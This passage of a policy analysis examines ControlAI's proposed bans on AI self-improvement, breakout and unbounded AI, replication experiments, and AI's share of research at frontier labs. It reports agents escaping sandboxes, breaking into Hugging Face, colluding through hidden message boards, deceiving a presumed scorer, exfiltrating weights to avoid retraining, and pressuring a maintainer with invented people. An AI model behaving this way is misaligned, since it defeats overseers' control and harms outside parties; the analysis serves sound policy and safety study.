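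The test also applies to only one AI at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that recursive improvement can happen through agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure working together, without one AI rewriting itself. One model might suggest experiments while others write the code and grade the results, with an engineer passing work between them. The whole system could then improve itself without any of these models playing a major role. To close this gap, *A Narrow Path* would have to add up the contributions, or state how much human involvement the rule requires and at which points.

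Distillation presents the opposite difficulty. The teacher and the student are both found systems, and the student's abilities come largely from the teacher's outputs, which looks like a major role on any reading. Yet the teacher does no research; it answers questions, and people collect the answers. If "development" includes supplying the training data, the rule would seem to prohibit distillation, which companies routinely use to make smaller and cheaper models.

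The chip exemption is harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because better chips and better algorithms both make the next model cheaper to train. *From AGI to ASI* cites AlphaEvolve, in which a language model guides a search for better programs, as a concrete example of algorithmic self-improvement. The plan would presumably count it against the developer if such a search found a faster way to do the arithmetic of training, but not if it found a better chip layout, although the gain might be the same size. One defence is that a chip design takes a long time to reach a working data centre, which keeps the hardware loop slow, as the plan intends, but a slow loop can still matter over 20 years.

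Miotti's reliance on courts is reasonable in principle, because judges regularly decide what words like "reckless" and "substantial" mean, but they do so after the event. By the time a court ruled that GPT-4 had helped too much with GPT-5, GPT-5 would exist, and quite possibly its successor too. A regulator that could give binding rulings in advance, as some tax authorities do, would work better.

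### Breakout and unbounded AI

Miotti expected the breakout rule to become relevant soon, but was surprised at how soon. In September 2024, while ControlAI was preparing the plan, OpenAI published its tests of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One test was a capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle solved by exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. The exercise was faulty, and o1 could not solve it as set. According to Miotti, the model gained high-level access to the virtual machine running the exercise, started a new environment there, and solved the puzzle in that. It got through one layer of confinement but did not leave the server.

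Whether this was a breakout depends on which layer counts as the environment. A regulator would have to define the environment beforehand, because a company could otherwise always claim that the real boundary was the next layer out. Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases. The company would have to prove that it is not deliberately developing models that can escape. If it found that a model could, it would have to remove that ability or constrain the model, and get rid of the model if it could do neither.

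A Narrow Path gives developers the option to constrain the model, so they may clearly leave the capability in place and build stronger containment, a point the Beijing wording left open. This makes the rule far more practical. It also makes the duty grow as models improve, which is useful because a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's.

The interviewer suggested that companies would want to prevent breakouts anyway. Miotti replied that they also have a short-term reason to take risks, because an agent with unrestricted access to a firm's systems can do more for the firm. He supports legal liability to strengthen companies' incentive to prevent breakouts but would not rely on it. ControlAI's brief goes further than the interview by also limiting what people may authorise. An AI system must not be able to reach external networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator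 considers the degree or scope of that access unsafe by design. A hedge fund, for example, could then not give its trading agent unrestricted internet access simply by authorising it.

Miotti compares the rule on unbounded AI to other engineering. Bridge builders work out beforehand how many cars a bridge can carry, and AI developers should similarly be able to say, before deployment and for stated conditions, that a system can do one thing and cannot do another. This is easy for narrow systems. A network trained only on medical images to detect cancer will not break into other computers, particularly if nobody connects it to anything that runs code. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than people do, but it outputs nothing else.

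The interviewer took this to mean that narrow systems are bounded and general ones are not. Miotti disagreed, saying that developers could bound a general system too, but that nobody had done it yet. They would have to do so for each capability that is illegal or of particular concern, such as helping to make biological weapons. One possible proof, he says, is that a model's training data contains no chemistry, provided that the model has not worked out any chemistry from the rest of the text. A developer can search a data set for chemistry, but it is harder to show that a model has not inferred any from billions of other examples. That would need new methods, which Miotti leaves to companies to invent.

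If nobody can yet bound what a general system can do, a strict regulator would have to prohibit every general-purpose language model, including ChatGPT, as soon as the rule took effect. This could make the rule the harshest of the four, although critics have paid more attention to the one on self-improvement. The brief softens the rule by calling for a "safety case", a robust argument for why the AI *won't* use the capabilities of concern, whereas in the interview Miotti wanted proof of what a system *can't* do. An argument about what a model will refuse is easier to make but also easier to get wrong, because it relies on the model's training and on safeguards that users may get around.

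### The dispute over the boundary

In October 2024, soon after the plan came out, a critic objected in detail to its rule on AIs improving AIs, calling it extreme. The critic thought the rules on breakout and unboundedness were reasonable, and that the limit on general intelligence might be. But they expected any line between major and minor AI contributions to be either far too restrictive for companies to implement or far too weak to be useful.

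The critic's main example was hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how large a step the algorithm takes each time it adjusts the weights. A search function trains a model repeatedly with different settings and keeps the best. The critic considers such a function trivial to write, and so something the plan should permit, yet its only purpose is to make models better. The critic also noted that many programmers now have an assistant draft a function and then edit it themselves. The programmer could often have written it alone, only more slowly, so it is unclear how much faster the work must become before the help counts as major. Laboratories would also constantly test the limit, because it obstructs the research they exist to do.

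ControlAI argued beneath the forum post of *A Narrow Path* that the definition of found systems limits the rule's burden, since the rule would apply only to a very small subset of AI activities and leave most innocuous software alone. The counterargument was that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights found by an optimisation method, so the rule would still be fairly onerous.

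The reply does settle which software the rule covers. Without the definition, a ban on AIs improving AIs might have covered the hand-written optimiser that trains every neural network, along with much ordinary software that tunes other software. The claim about a small subset is also plausible for the economy as a whole, since most people who use AI don't use it to build AI, and the rule would hardly affect a hospital or an accounting firm.

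But defining the helper cannot answer the critic's question of how much help is too much. If an engineer writes the search function, hand-written code is improving a found system, and the rule permits it. If a language model writes the same forty lines, the helper and its target are both found systems, and whether the rule permits the work again depends on the word "major". At the companies A Narrow Path is concerned with, practically every modern coding assistant is a found system. The definition therefore excludes almost nothing in the one place where the rule has to work, and the rejoinder is right about those companies.

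ControlAI could accept that the rule is burdensome, since a plan that assumes a risk of extinction can ask a lot of a handful of companies. The remaining objection would be that governments would refuse to impose the rule. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about politics and does not show that the rule is confused. This answer is awkward, however, because A Narrow Path exempts trivial functions precisely to make the rule less burdensome. A training program consists largely of functions that are trivial one by one. By 2026 several leading companies reported that AI wrote most of their new code, and a company could reach that point without any single function counting as major. The plan therefore needs a way to count AI's contributions in total, or it has to drop the exemption and accept the burdensome rule.

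The critic also argues that the self-improvement rule adds little, because the other three conditions already prohibit uncontrolled and dangerous systems. The rule would only help if an intelligence explosion produced such a system by accident, or if uncooperative people used AI to build one faster. The critic considers the accident scenario controversial and thinks other measures would work better against uncooperative people. A lighter plan could rely more on reacting to dangers as they appear and on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them.

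This argument is only as strong as the limit on general intelligence. If a regulator could reliably stop every system at the limit, the speed of AI research below it would not matter much. But the limit depends on compute and benchmarks, which are poor proxies. Miotti himself notes that developers once got massive gains from the same compute by changing the proportions in which they scaled up training. Another commenter on the plan called this its main weakness, because a government that watches large data centres cannot easily block progress in algorithms. AI systems that do research would speed up this progress, which is a good reason to want some rule on self-improvement, but inspectors who watch data centres would struggle to enforce that rule too.

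### The red-teaming sprint and later versions

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research contests on AI safety, held a sprint with ControlAI in which participants looked for weaknesses in Phase 0. One participant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, whose summary appears in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, reviewed Phase 0's six policies, tightened vague definitions, and concluded that the policies on capabilities were not technically sound. He also found too few incentives for states to join the treaty and unfairness in the licensing system. He recommended oversight that begins where chips are manufactured, and a moratorium on developing general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. He conceded that even these measures would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

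The moratorium in effect gives up on the function bans for now. A rule against a particular ability is hard to apply if nobody can tell what a system can do, and a pause on general systems avoids that problem. The rule on unbounded AI would have much the same result if a regulator read it strictly, so the participant's remedy is closer to the plan than it looks. The project's reviewer also singled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging matters most for the breakout rule, because the company could honestly report that it had found nothing.

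Another participant argued that Phase 0 assumes regulators independent of politics, which China's system does not offer. Under the plan, these regulators could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The participant thought that local governments would shield companies that bring growth and prestige, and pointed to the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, when authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Companies could also stay under a compute threshold by training several smaller models and merging them, although it is uncertain how capable the merged model would be.

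This criticism applies most strongly to the self-improvement rule. Anyone with a sensor can measure factory smoke, and a large data centre is visible from the air, but how a company divides its research between people and models appears mainly in its own records. The participant proposed requiring competence and verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese bodies under Party-led ministries. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material, however, whereas inspectors of self-improvement would be checking the company's own logs.

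ControlAI's wording has moved in two directions since 2024. In its brief, ControlAI states that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and applies this "particularly" to systems that people did not write by hand. This wording drops "major", and "particularly" makes the found-system definition a point of emphasis instead of a limit, so on a literal reading even a hand-written program that tunes another AI would break the rule. Elsewhere in the brief, ControlAI asks only for a ban on "autonomous self-improvement", a phrase it uses again in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission on American policy. ControlAI's later *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence itself, and monitor and restrict its precursors.

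Banning only autonomous self-improvement avoids the dispute over hyperparameter search, since a programmer who asks for a function and then edits it is clearly still involved. But it would also permit nearly everything the 2024 rule was meant to stop. Under such a ban, GPT-4 could have helped develop GPT-5 to any extent, as long as someone supervised.

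## Autonomous replication in tests and in the incidents of 2026

A ban on AI improving AI is hard to apply because someone has to judge how much of the work people did. Replication looks easier to judge, because a model copied to a second machine either responds to prompts or doesn't. Researchers have run replication tests on AI agents since 2023, and the agents have gone from failing at nearly everything to succeeding often. But the researchers have disagreed about whether AI systems can replicate, mostly because they gave their agents different amounts of help.

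### The parts of replication

To replicate without human approval, an agent has to do four things:

- get a copy of its own weights;
- obtain a computer that can run them, by paying for one or breaking into one;
- install the weights and the scaffolding there, so that the copy works;
- keep the copy running when people try to shut it down.

How hard each part is depends on the model. If the developer has published the weights, an agent can download them from a public website. Claude and the GPT models run on machines their companies control and normally cannot read their own weights, so they would have to steal them from guarded storage. Size also matters, because a small model fits on a single chip and a large one may need many.

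A tester can also give the agent any of these parts, so the claim that a model "can replicate" means little unless readers know which parts the tester supplied.

### The tests of 2023 to 2025

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot by ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR. The researchers built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to gaining resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers expected that further training could make the same models much more competent. They also thought their tests could not rule out replication by a next generation with about 100 times the effective compute, unless developers also tested those models partway through training.

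In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI models had crossed the self-replication red line. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) cites the group's work as showing that an agent with access to a file system can copy the file that holds its weights and start a new instance. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered thirty models from eight families, including several sizes and versions from the same family to show how the ability changes as models grow. Each model worked through a command line, repeatedly planning, acting and observing the result. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Berkeley safety group Palisade Research, one of these models, the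 open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts when the agent had direct access to the target machine.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested the component skills of autonomous replication separately. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, contain 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying them on a computer, and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is generous. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time scores above 50%, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. This measure makes sense for theft, where one success may be enough, but it overstates how well an agent would do if it had to get every part right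 in sequence.

The Fudan group and AISI could therefore study models of similar ability and appear to disagree. The Fudan group counted a working second copy as replication, and its agents started with the weights and a machine to put them on. AISI also tested whether agents could obtain resources and persist, but it never ran the parts as one sequence and did not claim that a model could complete them all in the real world. An agent that succeeds at each of the four parts 60% of the time would complete all four in only 13% of attempts (0.6⁴), so its scores on the separate parts could make it look more capable of replication than it is.

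It is unclear whether the Fudan agents crossed the Beijing group's red line, which concerns copying without human "approval and assistance". A researcher who puts the weights and an open machine within an agent's reach has arguably assisted it. But any company that gives an agent wide access to its servers provides the same assistance unintentionally.

AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% to about 60% between 2023 and 2025, but cautioned that the tests took place in controlled settings, not real-world conditions. The trend still shows the separate skills improving together, though it does not show how likely an escape is.

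### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In May 2026 Air and colleagues tested most of the steps of autonomous replication together. With a single prompt, they told an agent to break into a named server and set up a copy of a model there. The server ran a web application that the researchers had built with one weakness, which the agent had to find itself. They counted a run as a success if the model on the second machine answered when queried. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, using four common types of weakness.

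Some of the models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that ran on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47. These counts leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The larger model refused 77 times, so it made a working copy in 7% of all its runs. Leaving out refusals is reasonable when testing ability, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safety training, but it would be misleading when estimating how often the model makes copies when asked.

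The researchers could not let Claude copy its own weights, so they had it install the larger Qwen model instead. The table shows how far three versions of Claude Opus got in the runs they did not refuse.

| Model and release | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Copied the weights | Launched the model | Got a working reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
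| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

All three Opus versions took over the server almost every time. Later versions did better at the system administration that followed. Opus 4 rarely managed to move the files, while Opus 4.5 usually launched the model but seldom got an answer from it. GPT models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so in 12 of 36 runs.

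Opus 4.6's 81% success rate doesn't strictly measure self-replication, because the model it installed was Qwen, not a copy of itself. A rule against an AI copying "itself" wouldn't cover this case. The Beijing group's extension to new systems "of similar or greater abilities" probably wouldn't either, since Qwen did far worse than Opus 4.6 on the same test. But Qwen was installed with the agent's scaffolding and instructions, and could have continued the task. Air and colleagues mention that a rogue system could switch models in this way to run on cheaper hardware.

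The researchers also let copies make copies. In one experiment they launched Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. Without human intervention, it broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, the new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the third copy reached one in India. The researchers stopped the experiment after 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a larger set of trials with the 122B model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

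Palisade then built a simulator that extends these results to an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus generated 13,000 copies within twelve hours in this scenario, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The test servers had weak defences, and the agents knew which machines to attack. In the real world, an agent would have to find machines that are reachable and vulnerable and have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

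Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who took no part in the study, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". His main objection, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, is that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very easy to notice. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, and that companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intruder. The comparison with the 10-day median is weaker than it looks, because the median includes intruders who avoid conspicuous activity such as moving 119 gigabytes of weights. But such a transfer would look most normal on the machines best suited to hosting a copy.

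### Smaller machines, and offspring instead of copies

O'Reilly's objection depends on the size of the model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, examines models small enough to run on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. In one test, a model with nine billion parameters (weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

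They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. If it doubled every two days, it would take about four weeks to reach 13,000 copies. That leaves far more time to respond than in Palisade's simulation, but someone would still have to find the infected ovens.

Critics said Anthropic had not shown self-replication because the experiments were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If a stronger model on other hardware directed the process, the work shows that cheap devices can host a model, but not that the model on the device could make the next copy. The forecast extrapolates from the separate pieces, much like using RepliBench's scores to predict the whole. Bonifacic (2026), in *What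 happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems", and O'Reilly had made a similar point about Palisade's study, because malware has spread copies of itself for decades. An agent can also deal with unfamiliar machines, whereas a conventional worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, can use only the methods its writer gave it.

Hintze, an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, distinguishes copying a weight file, which is exact and takes little compute, from training offspring. This distinction makes replication harder to define. In his main experiment, a 1,791-byte program trains a tiny language model whose only skill is to write out the same program, which can then train the next generation. He followed the line for three generations, with 20 offspring from each parent. Between 14 and 15 of each 20 were exact copies,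 and the rest contained errors that stopped them from reproducing. In a longer version of the program, offspring inherited a harmless error, which gives natural selection variation to act on. Five of nine flagship models wrote a working replicator of this kind when asked.

A ban on copying weights would not cover these offspring, because each one is newly trained. A ban on any AI system able to reproduce would cover them, although they can do nothing else and pose no danger. Replication increases whatever harm a system can already do, so a ban that ignores a system's other abilities will cover some harmless systems. Hintze found that teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for large models, so copying the weights is the practical route for now. Hintze also found that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect. Better hardware and algorithms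 may change this.

These results pose a problem for the strictest version of the replication line, which prohibits any system that can replicate autonomously. Qwen3.6-27B can do this, at least against weak servers, and its weights are public. A regulator could forbid new models like it but could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Whether models copy themselves unasked

In these tests, researchers told their agents to replicate. A rule against unapproved copying depends on whether agents copy themselves without being told to. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the measured ability to replicate rose.

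Other experimenters have prompted attempts by giving models a reason to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In another study, from 2025, researchers gave models a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models tried to replicate.

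The February 2026 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a harsher version of this second kind of test, in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down services the agent has deployed, to reclaim resources. An attempt to replicate in this test is as ambiguous as one by the agent told to keep a website running at all costs, because adding a copy may be part of the job. The report treats copying as more serious when an agent disregards limits on resources or an instruction not to proliferate. A company that wanted to stay within an act ban could therefore give each agent an explicit limit on copies, which would make a breach easy to prove.

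### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to do either. OpenAI gave its account in August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

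OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off to show what the models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified weakness, but an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a shared internal service where they could leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

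Some agents reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Most were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose standard version was on sale to the public.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to get information about the program that scored their answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers by a forbidden method. In their recorded reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They went to great lengths to fool this check, but OpenAI's scorer had no such check. The investigators' account gives no indication that the agents were trying to spread.

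### Which bans the agents would have breached

The agents got past every layer of confinement and then entered another company's systems, so this was a breakout on any reasonable definition. In the 2024 o1 case, people could argue about which layer counted as the environment. In April 2026, according to Futurism, Anthropic said that a preview version of its model Claude Mythos had also broken out during tests, leaving its sandbox, reaching the internet and sending a message to a researcher's phone.

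A breakout rule might also have applied well before the attack. By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had gained internet access during training by circumventing controls, and a team inside the company noticed disallowed access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that the test need not be stopped. If the May episode had triggered the duty in *A Narrow Path* to remove the ability, constrain the model or get rid of it, OpenAI would have had more than six weeks to act before the break-in. This is a good argument for a breakout rule, provided the rule requires companies to report small escapes to someone outside the company.

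A rule about leaving an environment would not clearly cover what the agents did in May. They set up their first message board with login details that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any weakness, and contacted each other without leaving the environments where OpenAI had put them. Their messages later made the attack possible.

Whether the agents replicated is harder to decide, though the four parts help. The agents obtained many computers. They ran commands at Hugging Face and used another company's cloud machine as a base. They also persisted, in a sense discussed below. But OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes the theft of credentials, data and source code, and no copying of model weights. The independent investigators cannot settle whether any weights were copied, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach.

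The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched commands and sent back results, while the models issuing the commands kept running at OpenAI. Hugging Face's first disclosure, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his blog, called the attackers' control system "self-migrating", but only the channel for commands moved. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack subsided. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. If the agents had put working copies of their models on the captured machines, those copies could have kept running after the original runs ended.

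The agents' projects, by contrast, survived the end of individual runs. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. Neither model had to copy itself for this to happen, so a regulator who looked only for copied weights would have missed it.

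A ban on unapproved copies would not have made the group smaller, because OpenAI had started every agent itself. The company reported shutting down all work on the research model's family by 23 July, but then found another saved version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. If a developer can overlook a copy on its own machines, unapproved copies elsewhere will be harder to find.

The case that the agents breached a self-improvement ban is weak. They built shared tools and taught each other techniques, which made them more effective as a group, and under a literal reading of the Beijing clause they might have improved themselves without approval. But no agent changed its weights or trained a successor. A Narrow Path's rule covers AI with a major role in research on improving AI, and these agents were trying to defeat a test. Their conduct fits the Beijing group's line against systems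 that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own better than its line on copying and improvement.

One of the investigators thinks the next step could be closer to replication. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) predicts that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running covertly inside an AI company. If they did this by starting unapproved copies on the company's own computers, they would breach a replication ban without having to escape the company's systems. Her forecast is about ability, and she bases it on the rapid pace of progress as well as on this incident.

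### AISI's findings in the same month

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes their review of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

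None of the three bans fits this conduct well. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it stresses that they did not escape their sandbox or try to. It reports no copying and no attempt to improve a model. One agent did leave accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, much as happened at OpenAI. The closest rule is in ControlAI's brief, which would let a regulator forbid access to outside networks even when an operator has authorised it. Under that rule, AISI would have been at fault for granting access, whatever the agents did with it.

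## AI writing the code of AI companies: where assistance ends

An inspector looking for AI that improves AI has no second machine to query. The finished weights look the same whether a person or an AI wrote the training code, so the inspector has to study how the company works. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026. One can use them to check whether any rule would separate assisted coding, which hardly anyone wants to ban, from the self-improvement that the Beijing group and ControlAI wanted to stop.

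### What the two companies reported

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared code it runs, according to the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic cannot trace every line to its author and because ordinary programs generate some of the remaining lines.

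The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since a line count ignores quality. In March it asked 130 employees in its research teams how their output with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that the survey's sample, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

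Lines of code are a small part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much of the whole research effort Claude does. It is the source of the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its levels. At AL0 no AI is involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and a person only supervises. At AL5 it finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with nobody involved. In August, 26% of the work Anthropic measured was at AL4, up from under 1% in February, and none was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds must have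 been at AL3 itself.

Anthropic derived the 26% figure from internal records such as Slack messages, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The estimate could be too low, because an agent may have fixed something overnight without leaving a trace in the chat, or too high, because a pleased engineer may have written three paragraphs about what Claude did. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that something real must have changed, but the exact figure is uncertain.

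Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set itself this goal the previous autumn and, by its own measurements, met it on time. In mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

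The press repeated OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running around the clock beside each employee would come to about three, regardless of how much it achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A more revealing OpenAI statistic is that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and it says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The planning figure is weaker evidence than it seems,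 because OpenAI counts tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and a decision to abandon a line of research takes far fewer of them than the code for one experiment.

### A ladder of tasks

The work these companies describe runs from jobs that nobody would forbid to one that nearly every proposal would.

| Task | What the AI does | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixing a typo | Corrects a word in the training code | Routine |
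| 2. Writing a hyperparameter sweep | Writes a script that trains a model with many settings and keeps the best | Routine |
| 3. Speeding up training code | Rewrites the code until it runs faster and still passes the same checks | Far beyond a skilled person in Anthropic's test |
| 4. Generating or grading training data | Writes the examples, or scores the answers, from which another model learns | Common practice |
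| 5. Choosing and running experiments | Proposes hypotheses, tests them and decides what to try next | Strong on a problem with a fixed score, weak on two open questions |
| 6. Directing a model's development | Sets the aims, divides up the compute and decides when the model is finished | No company reports it |

For the third task, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up of a real training run. People also set the goal and the checks in advance, so the model does not decide what counts as success.

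The fourth task, grading another model's answers, does not fit a ranking by autonomy. The grader needs no plan, writes no code, and can grade each answer separately without information about what the grades are for. But its grades directly shape the next model's weights, which a typical coding task does not change. A rule that treats more autonomous work as closer to AI improving AI would rank grading too low.

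In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

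Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from its staff's real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what came before and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whose step was better. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The sample favours the models because it contains only moments when the person chose badly. On 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates hold generally, letting the model make every such decision would be better than leaving them all to the researcher only if the researcher chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time.

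Outside evidence is scarcer and less favorable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the results fit Anthropic's own account, in which agents excel when someone has defined how the work is scored and struggle when an expert has to judge whether a finding is worthwhile.

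### Share of the work and speed of the work

A reader who learns that AI writes 80% of a company's code may conclude that the company now moves five times as fast. It might, but only on assumptions that nobody believes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI. AI takes over 80 of those hours and does them ten times faster, in 8 hours, while the other 20 hours stay as they were. The project now takes 28 hours, and 100 divided by 28 is about 3.6. In general, if AI takes a share *p* of the original work and does it *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by

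1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for several shares and speeds.

| Share of the original work that AI takes | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
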